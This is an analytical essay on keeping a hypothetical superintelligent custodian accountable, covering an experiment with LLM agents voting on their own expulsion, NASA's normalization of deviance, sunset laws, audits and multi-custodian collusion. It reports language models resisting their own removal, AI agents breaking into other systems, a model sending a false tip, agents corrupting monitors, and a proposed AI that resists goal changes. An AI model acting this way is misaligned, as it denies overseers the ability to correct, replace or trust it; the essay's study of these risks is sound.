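A custodian might know what to change and still not change it. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put five copies of a language model in charge of a shared fishery for 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven fish a round and dropped out for good if it ran short. After each round's catch, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. The agents could propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal and previewed its effects for the agents, who could enact it by majority vote.

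In the easiest version, the lake could supply 50 fish a round and the group needed 35. In a harder one, the lake's capacity shrank until there was nothing to spare. In the hardest, it eventually supplied only 28, so the group had to draw on reserves, shrink, or let someone starve. Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five runs each, and counted a run as a success if the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had expelled a member.

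| Lake | Rules | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | No laws | 52.5% |
| Plenty | Agents make laws | 75.0% |
| Nothing to spare | With or without laws | 5.0% |
| Too small | No laws | 0% |
| Too small | Agents make laws | 2.5% |
| Too small | Laws, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Too small | Laws, with a stock of fish in reserve | 27.5% |
| Too small | One agent can pass laws alone | 15.0% |

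The gain under plenty is uncertain because it lost statistical significance when Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. The failure under scarcity is clearer, and it did not come from a lack of ideas. Across the three lakes, limits on catches made up 46.6% of the laws proposed, and 35.4% of those passed. Laws whose preview named a member to expel made up 16.9%, but only 1.6% of those passed. The agents adjusted their rules readily but almost never changed who belonged to the group. All eleven successes with extended reasoning involved expelling somebody, while ten of the eleven successes with a reserve kept all five agents.

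Self-interest explains part of this. Seven of the eight models were more willing to pass their own expulsion law when the preview named a peer than when it named them. But their self-interest was easy to change. In a separate test on the hardest lake, agents accepted their own removal in 34% of votes without any added sentence. That rose to 91% when one added sentence stressed duty to the community, and fell to 2.5% when the sentence stressed self-interest.

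For a custodian, approving an upgrade would be much like voting for its own removal. These results suggest that its designers could instil a willingness to step aside, but also that later training or new instructions could undo it. The experiment covers one fishery, groups of five and models much weaker than a superintelligence. Better reasoning helped considerably, so a stronger system might handle the same choice well.

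The form of the proposal also affected the vote. Approval of an expulsion law rose from 8.3% to 54.7% when Rehm rewrote it to take effect only in a later crisis, which meant the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had understood what they were voting on.

Founders could use the same effect by writing the custodian's replacement into its charter before any particular version or board had a position to lose. A fixed date would bring the replacement whether or not a better design was ready. If the charter let the overseers postpone it, they would be voting on each postponement while standing to lose their own seats.

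## Normalization of deviance and gradual drift into failure

A board that postpones an upgrade and sees nothing go wrong will find the next postponement easier to justify. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar habit at NASA. She called it the *normalization of deviance*, the process by which repeated departures from a safety standard become accepted. On 28 January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger with a fault its engineers had known about for years. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

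### How a burnt seal became normal

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Each was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing every joint. The second ring was a backup for the first. NASA and the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected a layer of putty to keep hot gas away from both.

In a 1977 test, a joint in the space shuttle's booster rocket opened under pressure when it should have closed, according to *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. NASA engineers objected to the design in writing in 1978 and 1979, but NASA kept it. In December 1982, NASA accepted that the joint's backup ring might not work and listed the joint among the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Its rules required a backup for such parts, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, days before the next launch.

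When engineers found a burnt ring, they usually reported it as a possible danger and analysed it. Officials then accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each time, they compared the new damage with what they had accepted before, although the original standard had been no damage. The table gives the main steps, taken from the Presidential Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*.

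| Flight | Damage | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a ring | Not mentioned in the next flight's reviews |
| February 1984 | Up to 0.040 inches, at two joints | "Acceptable" erosion |
| August 1984 | Up to 0.046 inches, and soot beyond a first ring | "Allowable" erosion |
| January 1985 | The worst leak of soot so far, on the coldest launch so far | "Acceptable risk" |
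| April 1985 | 0.171 inches, and 0.032 inches on the backup ring | A formal bar to launching, waived for every later flight |
| August 1985 | 0.064 inches | "Within experience base" |
| October 1985 | 0.075 inches | "Within previously accepted experience" |

In 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could eat at most 0.090 inches into a ring, and a test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. In April 1985, a ring was damaged to nearly twice the calculated maximum. NASA concluded that this ring had never sealed, and that the leak test before launch had used too little pressure to reveal the fault. It therefore raised the test pressure, although NASA and Thiokol both knew that the test blew holes in the putty through which gas could reach the rings. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with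 damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

Thiokol engineers argued against launching Challenger because forecasters expected freezing weather. Managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings and saw no link with temperature. When the Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four earlier flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. Challenger's joints were at 31°F. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of those four cold flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

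Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's book says she found that nobody broke a rule or took a risk they understood to be deadly, although many people concluded that managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule. Some testimony supports her. Several managers told the Commission that they had believed the backup ring would work in all but extreme cases. Other testimony fits her account less well. In December 1985, Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, wrote to his company's project director requesting closure of the file on the rings. When the Commission asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Sincere belief and pressure to clear paperwork probably both contributed. If Vaughan is even mostly right, this kind of failure doesn't require bad motives, so an aligned machine isn't automatically immune to it.

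### What 24 good flights proved

The physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the shuttle's risk within NASA in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

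The managers relied partly on their record of success, but a short record says little about a rare event. Suppose each flight fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ flights without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one, so the bound was about 12%. A record like that had a 79% chance of occurring if the engineers were right and a 99.98% chance if the managers were. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should have ended up only 56% confident in the managers' figure.

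Feynman thought the ring erosion found after flights was better evidence of risk than the flights' success. Managers had noted that the erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the rings to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam was not designed to crack, so the bridge has no safety factor. By 2003, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 missions, about 1 in 57, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

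### Columbia's foam

The second of these losses was Columbia, which broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Washington Times (2003) reported during the inquiry that foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least seven of the 70 launches NASA had filmed, although the agency had known of only four cases of such foam hitting a shuttle.

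The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that these losses violated design requirements, but that managers had come to treat them as a maintenance problem between flights. A few months before the accident, foam had struck another shuttle, and managers kept flying partly because they wanted to finish a section of the International Space Station on time. On the 3/n reasoning, even seven harmless losses in a row would have been compatible with a 35% chance of disaster at each one. (With so few trials the exact formula is needed, because 3/7 is too high.)

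The engineers and managers of 2003 knew the story of Challenger. In *The Silent Safety Program*, the Commission had criticised NASA's safety programme and noted that nobody invited a safety representative to the conference call on the eve of the launch. CAIB again described safety staff who did not speak up. Knowing about the mechanism was apparently not enough to stop it, though we can't infer from two disasters in one agency how often such knowledge helps.

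### Rasmussen and Dekker on drift

NASA officials at least reviewed many of the burnt rings. In a 1997 paper, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how an organisation can come close to disaster without reviewing anything. He pictured everyday work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third.

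1. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency.
2. Workers move it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things.
3. Both pressures act every day and push the work towards the accident boundary, which nobody can see precisely.
4. Safety campaigns push back, but only from time to time.

Backups make the drift harder to notice, because skipping one of several layers of defence has no visible effect and people learn that they can skip it. Rasmussen's example was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Staff responsible for loading, schedules and crews had each adapted their own work without seeing what the others had changed.

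Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, developed this into a general theory in *Drift into Failure* (2011). One of his cases is an Alaska Airlines jet that crashed in 2000, killing 88 people, after a screw that moved part of its tail wore out for lack of grease. The airline greased the screw every 700 flight hours in 1985, but only about every 2,550 hours by 1996. It had lengthened the interval in several steps, each of which less than doubled it, and the regulator had accepted the changes. Dekker concluded that searching for a broken part or a guilty person misses the cause, because every step can look reasonable. He also thought that the bodies meant to keep a system safe often take part in the drift.

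### Is drift visible only afterwards?

Critics object that drift is easy to find after a disaster, because investigators know the outcome and pick out the decisions that led to it. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* shows that shuttles had anomalies on many parts on every mission, so neither burnt O-rings nor falling foam looked like the warnings they later seemed. Most of the other anomalies never killed anyone, and the faults that an agency rightly learned to live with are rarely studied.

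*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) concedes that the full evidence exists only after a failure. It cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review shows that the concept fits many industries, but not that it can identify in advance which organisations will fail.

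People gave specific warnings before Challenger. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote that a failure in a joint between booster segments could cost lives. Such warnings are a weak answer to the objection that the danger is clear only in hindsight, because we would also need to know how many equally serious warnings were not followed by an accident. Signs that don't depend on the outcome are a better answer. Thiokol had predicted that no O-ring would lose more than 0.090 inches to erosion, and one lost 0.171. Anyone could have seen in 1985 that the prediction had failed and that officials had found an explanation that let them continue.

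Barkett and colleagues propose a further test of whether an organisation that changes its safety rules is learning or normalising deviance. If it is learning, the changes should follow new information about safety, whereas if it is normalising deviance, the rules should loosen when competitors get ahead. The test is imperfect, since a competitor's progress can also reveal something about safety, but it can apply to organisations that have not yet failed.

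### AI developers as an unfinished case

AI companies set many of their own safety thresholds and test their own products against them, much as a custodian might. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) drew attention to an essay by Johann Rehberger that applied Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance to AI. Both were concerned about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. Since no such attack had yet caused a spectacular loss, companies could get used to the risk.

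Barkett and colleagues extend the argument to AI developers as organisations. They identify four mechanisms behind past disasters: pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier success, information that gets stuck inside the organisation, and overseers who lose their independence. They argue that all four are present in the leading AI companies. They rely on published policies, press reports and public statements by people who have left, and acknowledge that this evidence could also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

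The clearest test is a policy change Anthropic made in February 2026. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter February 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer commit to delaying potentially dangerous work on its own if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

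By Barkett and colleagues' test, this looks like normalisation, because the new exception depends on competition. But Anthropic announced and defended the change, whereas NASA's officials seem not to have realised how far their standard had moved, so it resembles a deliberate trade-off more than the process Vaughan described. The argument for the change may be correct, since one company's pause might achieve little. However, the exception applies when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, and the next revision will start from the weaker promise.

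The Midas Project, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reported a consistent pattern across the major companies, whose commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. As a watchdog that tracks violations and policy changes, it is more likely to notice broken promises than ones companies quietly keep.

The training pauses of 2026 are evidence against normalisation. NASA, by contrast, never grounded the shuttle over its O-rings before Challenger. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and AI Central's *Profitable Panic* reports that the company moved 5–10% of its computing power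 to safety monitoring.

These pauses came after AI agents had entered other people's systems, and OpenAI will decide for itself when it is safe to resume. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, calls the company's approach reactive (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). He thinks the problem goes deeper than particular rules or laws, as quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

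AI Central thinks the alarm is exaggerated. It cites an Anthropic model that sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia website during a test. A spam filter caught the tip, and police said a person would have reviewed it anyway. Feynman would have objected to this reasoning, because a harmless outcome doesn't show that the system behaved as its designers intended. But AI Central also notes that nobody reports how often AI systems run without incident, which makes it hard to tell whether incidents are becoming more frequent.

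### What a careful reasoner would escape

Normalization of deviance needs a standard, signals that could be harmless or serious, and a disadvantage to stopping. None of these requires human members. A custodian without equals would face no pressure from competitors, but it would still lose something with every interruption.

A superintelligent custodian would avoid several of NASA's mistakes. It would include the undamaged flights in the comparison and know how little 24 successful flights prove. Its copies could share every report. It could store the original standard and measure each new signal against that instead of the last exception.

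Stopping would still be harder for a custodian than for NASA, because a grounded shuttle is safe but a suspended custodian leaves people unprotected. Suppose shutting the custodian down for a full inspection brings a 1 in 200 chance of a catastrophe. One of its copies makes an odd decision, and an investigation leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that the decision was a sign of corrupted goals. If corruption would be about as bad as the catastrophe, the custodian should keep operating.

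Continuing after every signal would be a mistake. After six signals, the chance that at least one was real is about 0.6%, which is more than the risk of the inspection. A careful custodian would therefore add up the chances and stop for the inspection at the sixth signal, whereas one that judged each signal separately would never stop. This reasoning depends on the estimate that each signal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the custodian should have stopped at the first signal. Like Thiokol's 0.090 inches, the estimate would come from a model of something that had never happened, and greater intelligence would not supply the missing cases.

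When Arike and colleagues studied drift in current models acting as trading agents, the agents seemed to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour even though their context still included the original goal. This gives some reason for concern, because agents that treat their own precedents as a guide could normalise deviance even if no officials persuaded them to accept it.

### Limits that the custodian sets for itself

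A custodian would have to revise its alarm limits as the world changed, and those revisions could loosen its standards overall even if each one was correct. Suppose the founders set 100 limits, half of them slightly too strict and half slightly too loose. The strict ones often trigger false alarms, and after each one the custodian investigates and correctly relaxes the limit. The loose ones trigger no alarms, so nothing prompts a review. Eventually every limit is either right or too loose, and the system as a whole is more permissive than when it began. To avoid this, the custodian would have to review the limits that trigger no alarms as often as those that do.

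A custodian could also change what a limit means. Feynman found an example in the shuttle's main engines. American aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After NASA found cracks, it argued that only a broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had failed. The change may have been reasonable, since cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. A custodian could decide that a copy of itself that misread the mandate had not failed as long as another copy overruled it. Its reported failure rate would then fall to almost nothing while misreadings became more common.

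Value drift would make this worse, because a custodian whose goals had changed would judge its limits by the new goals. The founders could require the overseers' consent before the custodian loosened any limit. But the custodian would know far more than the overseers about why a limit should change, and most of its requests would be justified.

### Overseers who stop asking

Overseers would learn to approve the custodian's requests after a long run of correct ones. Suppose the custodian reports 20 anomalies a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being serious. An overseer who served for 20 years would review 400 of them and have a 67% chance of never seeing a serious one. An overseer who never saw one would have no experience to contradict the belief that anomalies are harmless.

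Something similar happened between Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, before two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf. After decades of generally successful cooperation, the FAA had come to trust Boeing instead of checking its work, and when FAA engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. Overseers of a superintelligent custodian would have a stronger excuse for relying on its safety analysis, since it could do that analysis better than they could.

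A century without catastrophe would strengthen trust in the custodian more than it should. The upper bound on the risk of catastrophe would still be about 3% a year, so people could hardly tell from the record whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 a year or ten times lower. The bound also assumes that the risk is constant, but the risk would rise if years without catastrophe led people to relax their standards.

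The table shows an invented case in which the hazard starts at 1 in 100,000 a year and grows by 5% every year.

| Years of service | Actual yearly hazard | Chance of no catastrophe so far | Upper bound suggested by a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01% | 99.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.13% | 97% | 3% |
| 150 | 1.5% | 74% | 2% |
| 200 | 17% | 3% | 1.5% |

After 150 years, the custodian would most likely have a perfect record, and the overseers would have more reason than ever to trust it. But the hazard would be 1,500 times what it was at the founding, and a custodian that lasted another fifty years would be more than ten times as dangerous as the overseers would estimate from its record.

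Overseers could get better evidence by practising on deliberately planted faults. If they caught 300 out of 300, they could be 95% confident that they would miss no more than about 1% of faults of that kind. But only the custodian could readily invent faults as subtle as those a superintelligence might have, so the overseers would be relying on it to choose the faults, and it could choose ones it wanted them to find.

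## How remedies for one kind of decay affect the others

People usually adopt a remedy for one kind of decay, but it affects the others too. Resetting a copy of the custodian to a tested state, for example, removes its drift but also erases what it has learned since then. Human institutions have tried several remedies, including expiry dates on authority, fixed terms for officials, outside audits, competing agencies and the deliberate repeal of old rules. Overseers who can't devise a good enough test for the custodian could give its authority an expiry date and make it apply for renewal.

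| Remedy | Decay it reduces | Decay it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting copies | Value drift, loosened standards | Inertia, because copies lose what they learned |
| Periodic reauthorization | Value drift, an outdated mandate | Lobbying, contests between rival elites, accumulation of rules |
| Fixed terms for overseers | Favouritism, elite overproduction | Loss of skill |
| Outside audit | Favouritism, normalization of deviance | Accumulation of rules, rising costs |
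| Deliberate simplification | Rising costs, accumulation of rules | Undetected drift, because fewer checks remain |
| Several custodians | Drift in any one of them, inertia | Loss of cohesion, collusion, rising costs |

### Reauthorization in full

In 1976, Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive *sunset laws*, under which agencies close on a set date unless legislators renew them. Supporters expected the reviews to eliminate useless programmes. According to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, legislators rubber-stamped most renewals under the first wave of these laws. Texas has done better. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) credits the state's review commission with saving $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it received. But those savings average less than $30 million a year, in a state that now spends well over $100 billion annually.

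Ryan Quandt and Tanner Jones studied about 60 years of state data and found that adopting a sunset law was associated with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years (Quandt, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Archbridge Institute). A review procedure could hardly have so large an effect, and the estimate shrank when they excluded poorly matched states. The timing is more believable. The gains faded after about five years, which Quandt attributes to early reviews eliminating the weakest agencies while the others learned how to survive. A custodian would learn to survive reviews even faster, since it could predict what its reviewers would ask.

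Renewal dates can still help against value drift and inertia. They make overseers ask whether the mandate still fits the world, without anyone having to accuse the custodian of anything. But organised groups also know the dates. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argued that temporary laws increase what politicians can extract from interest groups, and she recommended a presumption against them. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, was more favourable and thought expiry should be the norm in some fields.

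The disagreement matters less for a custodian than what expires. Expiry dates on single exemptions weaken lobbying, but an expiry date on the custodian's whole mandate lets companies renegotiate every exemption at once. With 20-year terms, they would get that opportunity about fifty times in a thousand years.

Section 702, an American surveillance law, shows what can happen at such a moment. It lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including some exchanged with Americans. For almost two decades, lawmakers from both parties have wanted officials to get a court's approval before searching the collection for Americans. Congress passed two short extensions in April 2026 because it couldn't agree on a long one, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The House had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency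 to its version.

In June, Democrats refused another extension because they objected to President Trump's choice of acting intelligence director, and the law lapsed. Trump then opposed any renewal without a voter identification bill, as Roy reported in *Trump ties spy powers extension to controversial voter ID bill*. Neither dispute concerned searches of Americans' messages. By the autumn, some supporters wanted to attach the renewal to a larger bill that Congress had to pass. More than two dozen campaign groups objected that this would avoid an open vote on reform, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

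The lapse changed little. Court orders issued under the law stay valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, so collection could continue until March 2027. The Director of National Intelligence testified that collection of foreign communications had not fallen substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

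*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal of a temporary law depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply after a lapse, not on the law's merits. For a custodian, that permanent policy might be to have no protection. Suppose that a lapse would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe before anyone had a replacement ready, and that a corrupted custodian would be about as bad as the catastrophe. Overseers should then renew the mandate even if they think there is a 9% chance that the custodian is corrupted. They could hardly use the threat of a lapse to correct smaller problems, because the custodian's supporters would know that a lapse was too dangerous to allow.

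The founders could change this by making the fallback an older, tested version that takes over automatically after a refusal. If the chance of catastrophe under that version were 1%, overseers should refuse renewal as soon as they put the chance of corruption above 1%. The older version would know less about current dangers, so the founders would have to keep it reasonably up to date. Updating it could bring the drift back.

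Renewals would also affect the other mechanisms of decay. Ambitious outsiders would get a regular occasion to campaign against the sitting overseers. This would be healthy if the overseers were corrupt, but it would be dangerous if the outsiders only wanted their seats. The custodian's supporters would make promises to win votes, and each promise would add more rules.

### Fixed terms and rotation

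The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, for six months at most. In the traditional account, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks such limits worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he hadn't. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life two years later, after his armies had left no one able to enforce the limit. A custodian's power would be closer to Caesar's, so a term limit would depend on its willingness to leave.

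Goertzel gave his AI nanny that willingness through its 200-year handover clause. He thought a permanent constraint on new technology was undesirable and accepted the nanny's restrictions only as a temporary measure. A commenter on his article pointed out that the successor AI would itself be a threatening technology of the kind the nanny had to suppress, and that preparing it would take research and prototypes. The founders could exempt the successor from the ban, but somebody would have to decide which project qualified, and anyone who wanted to build a rival superintelligence would have reason to apply.

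Fixed terms are simpler for the human overseers. They stop a family from holding a seat for life and give more aspirants a turn, but they also leave the board with less experience. Suppose a new overseer needs five years to learn to judge the custodian's reports, and the board staggers its appointments evenly. With 20-year terms, three-quarters of the board could judge the reports at any time. With ten-year terms only half could, and with five-year terms nobody could. Shorter terms would, however, give the board some of the benefit that March found in newcomers.

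### Audit and simplification

An audit can cover only what the audited body records. In its campaign to extend Section 702, the American government cited an FBI claim that more than 99% of the bureau's searches complied with the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article arguing for reform, cites press reports of a court ruling against the government. Agencies had apparently used filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search, so neither the audit nor the annual count included it. The ruling is secret, so outsiders can't check the details. If the reports are right, the 99% figure could be accurate and still mislead people who relied on it.

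A custodian's overseers would depend on what it chose to log as a decision. They could reduce this problem by auditing effects that people outside the custodian can count. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns 2025) proposes that government inspectors compare the predicted costs and benefits of major regulations with the results. If overseers audited a ban on private biology laboratories this way, hospitals could count the treatments that patients lost, but nobody could count the plagues that the ban prevented. Overseers would therefore have much better evidence against the ban than for it, and if they relied on such audits alone, they would repeal too much.

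Deliberate simplification has worked in some industries. The US government abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled air fares and routes, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated railways and trucking. *Regulatory Reform Results and Challenges* (2024) reports that these and related reforms improved innovation and consumer welfare. Competition between airlines could replace fare control, and a separate agency went on regulating safety, but nothing comparable could replace a custodian's defences.

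Simplification could also remove the checks that prevent other kinds of decay. In any year when nothing goes wrong, isolated copies, stored originals and supervisors built from a second base model look like waste. A custodian trying to use fewer resources would have reason to remove them first.

### Rost's six tests

Audits and renewals both assume that overseers can tell whether the custodian is doing its job. Rost's framework shows how much depends on that assumption. He drew six requirements from political theory and AI safety research, tested each on an existing institution, and then applied all six to his superintelligence with a limited mandate.

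| Requirement | Question | Existing case | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Sentencing software | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others inspect, question and penalise it? | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might remove |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Failure that technical progress might remove |
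| Non-domination | Can people contest its power effectively? | European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower bodies can't? | EU law-making | Structural failure that better design might remove |
| Resilience | Could society cope if it failed? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might remove |

A *structural* failure is one that would persist however anyone built the system. Legitimacy fails structurally because people might not be able to follow the custodian's reasons even with full access to them. Rost contrasts this with a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk-scoring program whose workings its developer kept secret. Disclosure would have solved much of that problem, but it would not help if the reasoning were beyond any human reader.

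The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. He calls freedom from such power non-domination. Even a perfectly kind custodian would therefore dominate people as long as they had no effective way to contest its decisions. Institutional reform normally solves such problems by replacing officials or narrowing their powers, but here the problem comes from the gap in ability between the custodian and the people in its care.

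Rost is more hopeful about subsidiarity, the principle that higher authorities should do only what lower ones can't. The EU lets national parliaments object to draft laws on this ground. In 2012, twelve of them objected to a draft law on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission could legally have gone ahead, and said it withdrew the draft because governments didn't support it. Rost suggests boundaries that an independent court can enforce. This would work in clear cases, since a court could see that school curricula lie outside a mandate to prevent catastrophes. A court would find it much harder to settle the earlier dispute over cheap DNA synthesisers without trusting the custodian's account of the risk.

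The framework is most useful for explaining why the checks on a central bank can fail independently while those on a superintelligence would fail together. Suppose a bank's published minutes, its answers to legislators and the threat of replacing its leaders each fail as a check one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Legislators can keep the checks independent because they can see the inflation figures and hire their own economists. But if all three checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge the institution, and overseers lack that ability one time in ten, all three fail together one time in ten, a hundred times as often. A fourth check that depended on the same ability would add nothing.

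Rost finds that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on this shared ability. He still classes the failure of accountability as one that better technology might remove, though he concedes that he may be understating the problem.

He also responds to the objection that standards taken from democratic theory are bound to reject a superintelligent ruler, arguing that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. This argument is persuasive for accountability, where the result depends on how well people can test the system. It is weaker for non-domination, because a custodian without equals fails that standard almost by definition. He treats failure on any one requirement as enough to reject a proposal, while conceding that existing independent institutions do not satisfy all six perfectly.

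Some checks, such as fixed terms and choosing overseers by lottery, don't require overseers to understand the custodian. They would keep working after a loss of skill that disables other checks. But they would remove a sound custodian as often as a corrupted one, because they don't test for corruption.

Rost also suggests limiting such a system to work that people can judge by its results. This excludes a custodian's most important work, preventing catastrophes, because people have no result to judge when a catastrophe doesn't happen.

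### More than one custodian

Rost assumes a single superintelligence and says that several systems checking each other might change his conclusions, particularly on resilience and non-domination. Overseers could compare the advice of several custodians, and a disagreement would reveal a problem even to people who couldn't follow either argument. They could also shut one custodian down for inspection while the others kept working, which would make refusing a renewal much less dangerous.

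Competition between human agencies has sometimes given them a reason to be lenient instead of restraining each other. In 2007, the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status so that a different federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, would regulate it. That agency's funding came from fees paid by the firms it supervised, so it had reason to attract them. Countrywide was near collapse within a year. If governments could choose which custodian inspected their laboratories, and custodians received resources for each government that chose them, custodians would have the same reason to be lenient.

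Suppose a custodian has a 10% chance of becoming corrupted over some long period. With three custodians whose risks are independent, the chance that at least two are corrupted is 2.8%. But there is a 24.3% chance that exactly one is, and the two sound ones would then have to stop it. If corruption of a majority is a catastrophe, and a conflict with a corrupted minority becomes one with probability $k$, the total risk is

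$$0.028 + 0.243\,k$$

This is below 10% only if $k$ is less than about 0.3. Three custodians are therefore safer than one if they can contain a corrupted member without a disastrous war more than about 70% of the time. Shared flaws would weaken the case for three custodians, as they do the case for votes among copies.

Custodians that can restrain each other may instead collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that harmful coordination can arise even when each agent looks acceptable on its own. An overseer who inspected three custodians one at a time could therefore approve all of them and miss the problem. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that people can't watch millions of interactions a day, and that if they use AI monitors, the agents may corrupt them. Somebody would then have to govern the monitors, which raises the same problem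 again.

Custodians that wanted the same outcome would have much less reason to collude against people, but there would also be much less reason to have more than one. Their separate judgements would still be valuable if they had learned from different evidence. Rost's proposal that systems with different objectives should check each other is riskier, because the systems would have something to bargain over.

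### Does human correction keep the custodian honest?

Rost holds that no arrangement is acceptable unless people keep the power to correct or dissolve the system, because a custodian that had drifted couldn't judge itself.

Goertzel took nearly the opposite position and made his nanny resist changes to its goals. He accepted that its makers might then be unable to fix a mistake in those goals. As a partial answer, he proposed that the nanny stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misread its instructions, though he admitted that it might misread this instruction too. The commenter on his article thought that taking suggestions might work if they came only from a small group of exceptionally good thinkers who stayed sane through very long lives. Such a group would bring back favouritism and the struggle for rank, because its members would hold the most influential positions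 on Earth and almost never leave them.

The dispute turns largely on two quantities. Let $q$ be the chance that overseers notice and repair a corrupted custodian at a renewal, and $c$ the chance that they corrupt a sound one, for instance by adopting a lobby's definition of risk. Let $d$ be the chance that a sound custodian becomes corrupted by itself during a term. If $x_n$ is the chance that it is corrupted at the start of term $n$ and $y_n$ the chance at the end, then

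$$y_n = x_n + d(1-x_n), \qquad x_{n+1} = (1-q)\,y_n + c\,(1-y_n)$$

The table assumes 20-year terms with $d$ at 1% and $c$ at 2%. These are illustrations, not estimates.

| Overseers | Chance that the custodian is corrupted after 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| No power to change the custodian | 40% |
| Repair half of corruptions | 6% |
| Repair 1 in 20 | 37% |
| Repair none | 78% |

Overseers who do twice as much harm to a sound custodian as it does to itself are still well worth having if they catch half of its failures. If they catch only about 1 in 20, the custodian is no better off with them. The founding overseers might belong in the second row, but successors who had lost their skill could move towards the last row while holding the same powers.

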